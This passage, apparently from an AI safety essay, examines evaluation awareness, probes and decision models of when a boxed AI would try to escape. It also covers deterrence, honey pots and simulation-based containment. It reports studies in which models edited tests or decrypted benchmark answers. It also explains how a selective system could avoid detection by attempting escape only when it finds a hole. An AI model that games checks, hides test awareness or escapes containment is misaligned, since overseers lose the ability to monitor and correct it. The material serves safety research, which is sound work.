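They did this for 500 cases in each of three subjects. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. So it is reasonable to talk about the beliefs of a capable model, at least in decisions like these.

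The three subjects did not include the model's own situation, but the method should apply there too. Researchers could ask an agent how likely it is that a database is real, whether it would delete the database to save time, and what odds it would accept in a bet on whether the database is real. If a single probability accounted for all the answers, the agent would have something that works like a belief about the database.

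Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully while it reasoned, so attributing a belief to a model in general can be misleading. An agent might start a task thinking the task is real and decide halfway through that it is a test.

### What the model says

Most research on models' beliefs about their situation concerns evaluation awareness, which is either a model's ability to tell when it is being tested rather than used for real, or its tendency to think it is being tested. The ability is easier to measure than the tendency because researchers can ask the model whether it is in a test.

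In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the models reached an AUC of about 0.83, against about 0.92 for people. AUC is the chance that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

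The study shows that models can often recognise a test when asked whether they are in one, but this doesn't mean they think of the possibility unprompted in the middle of a task. Similarly, if a bank asks a customer whether yesterday's caller might have been a fraudster, the customer may well say yes, even though the call seemed normal at the time.

A model's answer may also leave out part of what it knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict which patients had the condition even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so those probabilities left out some of what the models knew about the diagnosis. For the strongest models, the decisions helped only a little.

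Another approach is to read a model's reasoning without asking it about tests. Developers usually have a second model search the reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". Not asking avoids suggesting to the model that it might be in a test, but the search misses every case in which the model recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

The two methods can even point in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models:

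| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests but mentioned them less, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was less aware of them.

Unprompted remarks may also depend on how operators set up the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness disappeared, even in capable models, after researchers deleted instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking. The reasons a model gives for its actions may also be wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models chose systematically, but the factor they named as most important only partly matched the factors that best explained their choices.

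### What its choices imply

A model's choices can reveal a belief it never states. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points.

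As with the system in the locked room, though, choices depend on goals as well as beliefs. Suppose that a system tries to escape only if

$$pG > (1-p)L$$

where *p* is the chance of success as the system sees it, *G* is what it would gain by escaping and *L* is what it would lose by failing. A system that puts its chances at 5%, with *G* = 10 and *L* = 1, stays put because 0.5 is less than 0.95. A system that puts its chances at 90% but has nothing to gain stays put as well.

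The same problem affects experiments that try to change a belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only went from 57% to 53%. The older model may have ignored the line, already assumed it was in a benchmark, or believed the line and not cared. The author calls the work very tentative.

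### Reading internal activity

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers describes an ambitious alternative, tools that would keep a running log of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, desires and similar attitudes, though existing tools are much cruder.

The most common is the linear probe. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a direction in these numbers that separates one kind of prompt from another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other mentioned an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations,

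$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along *v*. A low score means that the activations resemble those for the evaluator prompts.

They tried this on six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7. The models rarely mentioned tests, though. A judge model, told to choose the lower score when in doubt, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The probe also did little to predict which prompts would lead to remarks about being tested. Its correlations were below 0.19 and mostly no better than those of a random direction.

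Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations along this direction towards the test side, the outputs expressed more awareness of being tested, with scores rising by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, but this result doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide whether it is being tested.

Anthropic uses internal readings in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. These percentages exclude transcripts where awareness had no visible connection to a choice, so the models may have recognised tests more often than this. Anthropic's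 *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Some newer tools translate activations into English, but a description such as "the model suspects a test" may not reflect a belief the model holds. The tool can start from the same base model as the model it describes, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the two then share prior assumptions, so the description may be the tool's guess. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another possibility, called text inversion, in which the tool reconstructs the words near the activation and rewrites them. If the prompt mentions an exam, its description can then mention an exam even if the tool detected no belief about one.

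To test these tools, researchers need cases where they already know that a model has silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create some by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that behaves this way. Then they trained it on examples edited to keep the symbol in the answer but remove any discussion of tests from the reasoning.

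Tools built on the original model could only weakly predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72, and the best version of an Activation Oracle, which answers questions about activations, reached 0.63. Each was close to chance on at least one set. These figures probably overstate how well the tools work, since they come from the best of many versions and the trained model relied on fairly obvious cues.

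### A belief, or the style of exam questions?

Even a high score may have nothing to do with a belief. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' prompt sets, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Devbunova tested for this kind of shortcut in an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions, which are often multiple-choice, from ordinary chat, so the probe could learn to recognise only the layout. Devbunova therefore rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions and looked for test material that reads like conversation. The table gives the share of each kind of text that two probes classified as tests.

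| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting layout. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it.

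Training on both layouts fixed most of these errors, but that doesn't show that the second probe detected a belief. The conversational test items were opening lines from a single set of dialogues, and the probe was trained on other lines from that set, so it may have learned to recognise the dialogues too.

This weakens earlier evidence from probes. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model could separate real-world tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models. If the probes were detecting layout, larger models may only represent layout more clearly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same problem for tools that produce English, because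 a state that encodes benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would pass the same checks as a belief that the model is being tested.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a more demanding standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To count as a belief, an internal state should be accurate, cohere with related beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and help determine what the model does. The usual probe fails the requirement to work across subjects when the layout changes.

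There is some evidence that Donnelly and colleagues' model responds to more than layout. When the system prompt only identified it as one of the fictional models, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the prompt also said that this was not an evaluation, the rate on the same questions fell to 0.1%. Telling the model that it was in deployment barely changed the rate (98.3%), perhaps because people also test deployed models. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers had trained the model to follow a rule about evaluations, and it could partly follow that rule by reacting to the word "evaluation".

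A stronger case comes from BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. To do that, the model had to identify the specific test, not just sense that a question sounded like an exam, and act on what followed from it. This is about as good a reason as anyone has for attributing a belief to a language model.

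Most of the numbers above therefore measure either a model's ability to classify tests or its sensitivity to their style. Only a few results suggest a belief about the situation, and those concern whether it is a test. A model that knows it is in a test may still have no view about whether its network barrier would hold or whether anyone is watching. To measure those beliefs, researchers would have to change one fact at a time. They could give the bug-fixing agent the same task with the network open or blocked, then with a supervisor present or absent, then with real or invented customers, and see which of its answers, choices and activations changed.

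## How do barriers and beliefs each change the risk?

The earlier rule for when a system would try to escape, *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, left out the possibility that there is nothing real to escape into. A bug-fixing agent that finds an open connection may suspect that the servers at the other end are fake, in which case even a successful escape would gain it nothing. Adding this suspicion to the rule gives a small model of how barriers and beliefs affect risk. The model's numbers are invented, so it can show how these factors combine but not how large any real risk is.

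### A small decision model

Some letters have new meanings here:

- *s* is the true chance that an attempt succeeds, if the outside is real.
- *ŝ* is the system's own estimate of *s*.
- *q* is the system's credence (the probability it assigns) that the apparent outside is a test.
- *G* is what the system gains from a real escape.
- *C* is what it loses if the operators catch it.

Staying put is worth 0. In a test, the operators catch every attempt, however well it seems to go. The system therefore expects to get *G* only if the outside is real and the attempt works, which has probability (1 − *q*)*ŝ* in its view. Otherwise it loses *C*. It tries when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

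$$(1-q)\hat{s}\,G > \big[1-(1-q)\hat{s}\big]\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-q)\hat{s} > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

With *G* = 9 and *C* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the system tries to escape whenever it estimates the chance of a real escape at more than one in ten. Suppose the barrier is weak and the system estimates its weakness exactly, so *s* = *ŝ* = 0.3. The last column of the table assumes that the outside is in fact real.

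| Credence that it is a test (*q*) | Chance of real escape, as the system sees it | What it does | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Tries | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | Tries | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | Stays | 0 |

The belief doesn't change the risk until *q* reaches two thirds, when the risk drops to 0. The barrier is still as weak as before, so if a system at *q* = 0.8 finds convincing evidence that the outside is real, the risk jumps from 0 to 0.3.

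Real operators wouldn't see such a sharp switch, because they don't know *G* or *C* and have to average over many possible values. But a change in the system's beliefs can still undo most of their protection without altering anything they can inspect.

### What a strong barrier guarantees

Suppose the operators install a barrier that stops all but one attempt in a thousand (*s* = 0.001). The risk from a single attempt is then at most 0.001, whether the system thinks the outside is real, thinks it is a test, or has never considered the question. If the system knows how strong the barrier is, it won't try, because 0.001 is far below 0.1. If it greatly overrates its chances, it will try and almost certainly fail.

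The barrier's guarantee holds whatever the system wants or believes, though any value of *s* assumes that the system has certain abilities and that someone has set up the box correctly. The guarantee from belief holds only as long as *q* stays high enough, *G* doesn't grow too large compared with *C*, and the system weighs them as the model assumes. Operators can test their barrier by attacking it, but they have no equally direct test of a belief.

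The limit applies to each attempt separately, so repeated attempts can still defeat the barrier. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.63. Restraint lowers this chance by reducing the number of attempts.

To see how much the two kinds of protection add to each other, suppose the operators run the system 1,000 times. With only the strong barrier, the system tries to escape once in every run. With only the belief that the outside isn't real, it tries only if it realises the belief is false, which happens in one run in a thousand, and it then has a 0.3 chance of getting past the weak barrier. With both, it has to realise the belief is false and then get past the strong barrier.

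| Protection | Chance of escape per run | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong barrier only | 0.001 | 63% |
| Belief only | 0.0003 | 26% |
| Both | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that the two protections fail independently, which is optimistic. A live network connection, for instance, gives the system both a way through the barrier and evidence that the outside world is real, so one mistake can defeat both protections.

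Carlsmith argues that discussions of AI alignment focus too much on two extremes: systems that people could trust with any amount of power, and restrictions that would hold however bad a system's motives were. Societies control crime by making it difficult and unlikely to benefit the criminal, and by teaching children that it is wrong, rather than by relying on either extreme. The table partly supports this mixed approach, at least for systems that a barrier can plausibly hold.

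### How the same belief can raise the risk

So far, believing that nothing is real has only made the system safer, because this system wanted something from the outside world. The same belief has a different effect on a system that cares about real people.

Imagine an agent whose task is to speed up a database. It could do this by deleting customer records, which would improve its result by *B* = 1 but do harm *H* = 10 if the customers exist. The agent counts harm to real people in full and harm to invented people as nothing. It deletes the records when

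$$B > (1-q)H$$

or 1 > (1 − *q*) × 10, which means when *q* is above 0.9. At *q* = 0.95 it expects only 0.5 units of harm and goes ahead. If the customers are real, the harm is 10. The agent's values were good throughout, and it would have left the records alone if it had been less sure that it was in a test. Some of the AI systems that attacked real organisations in 2026 may have gone wrong in roughly this way.

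The table compares this agent with the would-be escaper behind the weak barrier.

| *q* | System that wants to escape | System that cares about real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Tries | Leaves the records alone |
| 0.8 | Stays | Leaves the records alone |
| 0.95 | Stays | Deletes the records |

Operators who don't know which of these systems they have built would want *q* to be between two thirds and 0.9. This safe range depends on the numbers chosen. If the harm were 2 instead of 10, the caring system would delete the records at any *q* above 0.5, and the other system would still try to escape at any *q* below two thirds, so no value of *q* would be safe for both.

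Trust in the box can have a similar effect. If an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a barrier or a supervisor would stop anything dangerous, it will discount the harm by 95% and may delete the records even though it knows the customers are real. People do this too, as when a driver who relies on automatic brakes follows the next car more closely.

Suspecting that it is boxed can also lead a system to search for holes, which it would have no reason to do if it had never thought of itself as confined. On Carlsmith's account, an AI seeks power in the dangerous way only if its planning considers an option of that kind, and it can fail to consider one that it would have liked. A search can therefore change the system's decision. At *q* = 0.8, the would-be escaper stays put when it thinks an attempt has a 30% chance of working. If it finds a hole that it expects to work nine times in ten,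 its chance of a real escape becomes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and it tries.

### Why few attempts prove little

Operators might try to learn whether a system is persistent or selective by counting how often it tries to escape. Suppose they run a system 1,000 times, and 10 of these runs have a hole it can get through. A persistent system tries every time, so it escapes 10 times and fails 990 times. A selective system tries only when it sees a hole, so it also escapes 10 times but never fails.

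The two systems do equal damage, but only the persistent one gives any warning. If the holes occur at random, it fails about 90 times on average before its first escape, which gives someone plenty of time to notice. The selective system's first visible attempt is also its first escape. There is about a 35% chance that none of the first 100 runs contains a hole, in which case the selective system would complete all 100 without a visible attempt.

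The success rate of the attempts is just as misleading, because it is 1% for the persistent system and 100% for the selective one even though both faced the same barrier.

In the decision model, a system needs no special cunning to be selective about when it tries to escape. It stays while it sees no hole, because *ŝ* is close to 0, and tries to escape when it sees one, because *ŝ* rises. The better a system is at judging its chances, the fewer hopeless attempts it makes. So if a new system tries to escape less often than its predecessor did, it may have better motives or just better judgement.

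Honey pots can reveal more, but if a selective system suspects a trap, its *q* rises, so it will ignore them too. It may still use a real hole that looks more convincing than the honey pots.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

In the model, operators can discourage an attempt by lowering *ŝ* or raising *C*. Cold War strategists called these options deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. Glenn Snyder drew the distinction in 1959. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's related point that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions while defence reduces the enemy's capability. The same article gives a formula by Alexander George that compares an attacker's possible losses and gains, each weighted by its probability,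 much as the model does here.

The system at *q* = 0.5 tries to escape because it sees a 0.15 chance of real escape. The operators could stop it by denial, strengthening the barrier until *s* and *ŝ* are both 0.19. The system would then see a 0.095 chance of real escape, just under the threshold. They could instead use punishment, raising *C* from 1 to 1.6, which lifts the threshold to about 0.151. Either way, the system stays. But if it then becomes certain that the outside is real, it will try to escape in both cases, with a 0.19 chance of success against the stronger barrier and a 0.3 chance against the original one.

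Denial therefore keeps some of its value when deterrence fails. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study, notes that a capability to deny is by definition a capability to defend. It also reports that some classic theorists considered denial more persuasive than threats, because an attacker can see troops on the border but has to guess whether the other side would carry out a threat. A boxed system would similarly have to guess whether its operators would shut down a product that earns them money.

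One formal result seems to favour punishment for the systems that people worry about most. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, modelled a defender who divides a fixed military budget between denial, which lowers the attacker's chance of winning, and punishment, which increases the harm the attacker suffers. Against a much stronger attacker, small amounts of denial achieve almost nothing, whereas each unit of punishment adds the same harm. A much weaker defender should therefore spend everything on punishment, a roughly equal one should choose denial, and a dominant one should buy both. Operators facing a system far more capable than themselves look like the weaker defender.

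That advice doesn't apply to boxed systems. In Nakao's model the attacker is punished even after winning, as a country would be if it conquered a neighbour but lost several cities to missiles. A system that has escaped may be out of its operators' reach, so it risks punishment only if it fails. If it is sure the outside is real, a *C* of about 4 is enough to keep it in when *ŝ* = 0.3, but when *ŝ* = 0.99, *C* would have to be 891, or 99 times what it hopes to gain. Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that could take over the world very easily by many different routes. It would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that suited any scruples it had.

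Punishment also deters a system only if the system minds it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions. After a sanction, the median time until the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile told it to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict, so the sanction may have been closer to a reward than a punishment. If so, *C* in the model was zero or negative, and such a system tries to escape whenever it sees any chance of success. This case shows that operators can't set *C* without knowing what the system wants, though one agent with an unusual profile can't show that sanctions never work on AI systems.

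Whether a threat deters the system also depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. *What Deters and Why* argues that states often disregard a deterrent because the alternatives to attacking look worse. Its example is the Soviet Union in 1979, whose leaders were so afraid of losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading Afghanistan. The decision model sets the value of staying at 0, but a system that expects its operators to replace it might value staying less. If staying is worth −0.5, the threshold for trying to escape falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the system that stayed at *q* = 0.8 now tries, because it puts its chance of real escape at 0.06. Harsher conditions inside the box, even if meant to prevent escape attempts, could therefore cause them by making staying less attractive.

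### Security that depends on a secret

A hidden alarm may catch an escape attempt, but it can't deter a system that doesn't know about it. Telling the system about the alarm might discourage it from trying, but would also let it plan around the alarm. The belief that everything is a test, by contrast, protects only as long as the system doesn't find out that the outside is real.

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule about this kind of security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not need to be secret, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which only the key is secret and everybody may know the method. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas extends the rule beyond ciphers, arguing that every secret is a place where security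 can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

For barriers, the rule suggests rating a box as if the system inside had read its full design. Hiding the design can still help, but operators should count that as a bonus. Babcock and colleagues' list of container requirements fits this approach fairly well, except where it relies on the system being unable to study the automatic checks.

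A false belief is a poor safeguard by the same standard. If a system is safe only because it wrongly thinks it is in a test, the operator has to keep the truth from every running copy, despite everything the copies read and every real consequence they observe. This secret is also harder to replace than a password, which an operator can change within minutes. If the system finds out that its customers are real, the operator can restart it from an earlier copy, but the evidence that gave the secret away may still be there. And if an account of the trick gets into the training data of later systems, they will start out knowing it.

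Operators don't have to deceive a system to keep it unsure of when they are checking, though. They could truthfully tell it that they check one action in ten, chosen at random, and keep secret only which actions they pick. That choice works like a cryptographic key, because the method is public and the operators draw a new secret each time. Armstrong's random checks on an oracle's answers work this way.

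### Does a capable system calculate?

In the model, the system is an agent that multiplies probabilities by pay-offs. One might object that real AI systems don't do this. They may follow rules without weighing them, or react to the wording of a request, in which case a threshold of 0.1 would not correspond to anything inside them.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. Besides considering the option, a system that seeks power in the way he worries about has to be able to make plans, its behaviour has to result from that planning, and it has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. A language model might be able to plan without its outputs resulting from a plan. He still thinks companies will probably build systems that meet these conditions, because good planning makes an AI useful for a week-long project.

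Experiments on current systems have had mixed results. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had each of twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant in an invented company and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they said about fines.

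When no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time, provided that it was worded as a requirement. A model that only weighed expected gains against penalties should have broken the rule most readily in that condition. Compliance by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% when it was told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when the fine was large and the audit likely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time with or without the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the fall for Gemini is much too large to be chance.

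Only some models weigh whether an escape attempt is worth the penalty, but a model that doesn't can start doing so when someone specifies a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a fee. Announcing a weak penalty for a boxed system's escape attempts might therefore be worse than simply forbidding them.

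The models that treated the rule as binding also did not follow it reliably. When the rule was worded as information, the fine was small, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, each of the twelve models complied in at most 9% of trials. A deadline doesn't change the fine or the chance of an audit, although it makes the certified suppliers' slower delivery a bigger drawback.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) more directly tested the effect of the threat of getting caught. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the runs, they also told the model that a human auditor would review every file change. The table shows how often each model cheated, either by editing the tests or by writing code to satisfy the faulty one.

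| Model | No auditor mentioned | Auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Two models cheated less when they expected an audit, as the decision model predicts for a system that counts getting caught as a bad outcome. The others hardly changed. The effect was not statistically significant in Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, which covered five of the models and left out Kimi K3 and Gemini. Threatening to shut the model down made no difference to the three models in that analysis that cheated, although the threat should make failing honestly less attractive. Repeated criticism for failure raised their cheating from 68% to 86%.

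Ozer and Nti's most effective change was to add a sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests and that they should report any conflict. The sentence contained no threat, yet none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs that included it. Much of the earlier cheating was therefore probably a response to conflicting instructions rather than a gamble on escaping notice. The models had been told both to follow the specification and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and many of them put the tests first.

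The objection is therefore right about many current systems, because the model is too simple to describe how they decide. It fits best where a system has already begun to weigh the consequences of its actions. This matters much more for the protection from belief than for the barrier. A barrier with *s* = 0.001 limits the risk of each attempt whatever led the system to make it, while a system's belief that it is being tested protects only if the system responds to that belief as the model assumes. If there is a 10% chance that the system would try to escape regardless of what it believes, the risk with the weak barrier is at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is 30 times the risk of an attempt on the strong one.

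## Can doubt about what is real keep a system in its box?

If a system behaves well only because it thinks nothing outside is real, the protection ends when it finds out otherwise. Two proposals try to solve this by controlling what the system believes about reality, and people often confuse them because both use simulated worlds. In the first, the system doesn't know there is an outside, so it never thinks of leaving. In the second, it knows there may be an outside but can never be sure it has reached it, so it behaves well in case someone is still watching from outside the simulation.

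The first of these proposals works best if the system never suspects that anyone is judging it, but the second works only while the system suspects that someone is.

### A world without an outside

The leakproof simulated world that David Chalmers discussed belongs to the first proposal. The makers of that world have to stop information from getting in as well as out, because a system that knows about people can work out how to influence them.

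Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, turns this into a method for testing AI agent designs and calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. The agents spend their whole lives in a low-technology world and have no words for computation or simulation. A simple simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and an elaborate one could be a detailed fantasy world where magic replaces technology. Magic gives the agents a hard subject to master and can include equivalents of nuclear weapons. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to save or destroy its world, and the developers see which it does. For the riskiest agents, little or nothing leaves the simbox except a score.

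Cannell expects these agents to remain contained because they know so little. A genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become someone like Plato, who would not have threatened anyone running the simulation. A superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short life, but Cannell thinks this would take about as much computing as a whole civilisation uses, and that the operators would notice. He advises against trying to contain a superhuman system that has already read much of the internet.

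That advice rules out most of today's leading systems, since language models learn from text that people wrote. Developers would have to train new agents inside the simbox. Cannell hopes this would add only about one training run to a project, because developers could experiment in simboxes and then train the best design once on real data. But the simbox would have tested only the design, and the agent that people eventually use might behave differently because it would have learned from different data, including accounts of how developers test AI.

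Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. If an agent believes that a god will reward good deeds after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness reveals little about its motives. Inspecting its mind for those motives at every important decision could take too many resources. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose inhabitants don't believe in divine judgement, or believe in a god who judges them on something irrelevant. The Aztecs, for instance, believed in a special paradise for people who died by lightning or drowning. Human history isn't encouraging. Cannell remarks that our own world, if it is a simbox, seems poorly designed, because so many societies have come to believe in moral judgement after death.

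A simbox is also poorly suited to useful work because useful questions give information away, as Armstrong warned. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a system whose memory holds only facts about peptide chemistry. A clever enough system could use the choice of facts to infer a good deal about the state of human science, the instruments chemists use and the societies that built them. Even a system with no data could study the design of its own code.

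### Behaving well in case someone is watching

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a version of the second proposal that uses nested worlds. If a system behaves well in one simulated world, its operators move it to a richer one, and then to another, so that when it reaches the real world it can't be sure that world is real.

Bostrom later described a version of this idea, called anthropic capture, in which the operators may not have to build any worlds. The name refers to reasoning about what observers can infer from their own existence. A civilisation far more advanced than ours could run vast numbers of simulated worlds, and including early AI systems in them would take few resources, because such systems use only a small part of one planet's resources. If even a small share of advanced civilisations run such simulations, most early AI systems may be inside one, so any particular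 system should take seriously the possibility that it is too.

The argument that this doubt will keep a system in its box has four premises:

1. The system gives real weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation.
2. It thinks that whoever runs the simulation rewards good conduct.
3. It cares enough about that reward to give up what it could gain by leaving.
4. No evidence it can collect settles whether it is in a simulation.

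A variant of the earlier decision model shows how the first three fit together. Suppose the system is certain that it could escape. Let *q* now be its credence that it is in a simulation, *r* the chance that the simulators would reward it for staying in its box, and *k* the chance that they would reward it for leaving. *R* is the value of the reward, and *G* is still the gain from a real escape. The system stays if

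$$q\,(r-k)\,R > (1-q)\,G$$

In the earlier model, a system without this doubt stayed in its box only if it thought an escape might fail. Here the doubt keeps the system in even though nothing can stop it from leaving, so the idea appeals to people who are skeptical that any barrier could hold a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a line in the sand might restrain such a system better than a steel door, even if the simulator it fears doesn't exist.

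The table shows how sure the system has to be that it is in a simulation when *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.

| Gain from a real escape | Credence needed to stay |
|---|---|
| Equal to the reward | Above 83% |
| 1,000 times the reward | Above 99.98% |
| 1 billion times the reward | Above 99.99999998% |

Which row applies depends on the system's goals. In Bostrom's example, a system that wants forty-five virtual paperclips could get everything it wants from a simulator, so it has good reason to please one. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible could make far more in a real universe than in a simulated one. It may therefore act almost as if it were certain that its world is real, even if it thinks it is quite likely to be in a simulation. Unfortunately, systems with unlimited goals are the ones people most need to contain.

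This safeguard can also fail if the system cares about the wrong world. If it cares only about the world it sees, a reward in another world won't influence it, although the threat of a shutdown might still work. If it has specific wishes about the real world, the possibility of nested worlds gives it a reason to look for the outermost one. The third premise also conflicts with another safeguard, because the low-bandwidth oracle has to care only about its next reward and would ignore a simulator who planned to reward it later.

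### Can the system find out?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks the fourth premise in *Distinguishing test from training*. He argues that the real world differs from any simulation people could build, in ways they can't hide:

- It is the first place large enough to explain where the system and its makers came from.
- It contains far more computing power than the system itself uses, which the system could check with experiments on flowing liquids.
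- If the system makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people may follow within a day. Operators could fake a billion stupid trades but not a billion intelligent reactions.
- Its physical laws are simple, while a game such as Minecraft is full of arbitrary rules.

Soares thinks operators would have to tamper with a superintelligence's thoughts to keep it in doubt about what is real. For instance, they might have to insert a false memory of the result each time it measured the size of its surroundings. A suspicious system could resist by using the supposed computing power to factor a very large number and then relying on the factors in its later plans. If the factors were fake, the plans would go wrong. Soares concludes that anyone who understood a mind well enough to keep fooling it could use that knowledge to build a system they didn't need to fool.

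Bostrom had already answered part of this in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argued that simulators only need to fill in details where someone looks. Computers are harder to fake, because people use them to get results that they can check independently, but an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate every computer on Earth exactly.

The size of the world is good evidence against a simulation run by the system's developers, but not against one run by a far more powerful civilisation. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a superintelligence might worry a little about such powerful simulators, but points out that this worry has little to do with whether people first trained the system in nested worlds.

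A system has good evidence about what its own developers want, because they test it and retrain it when it misbehaves. But a very capable system could probably tell when it had left their simulations, and even today's models recognise many tests. It can't rule out more powerful simulators, but it has no such evidence about what they want, which is probably the most serious problem with the argument that doubt would keep it in its box.

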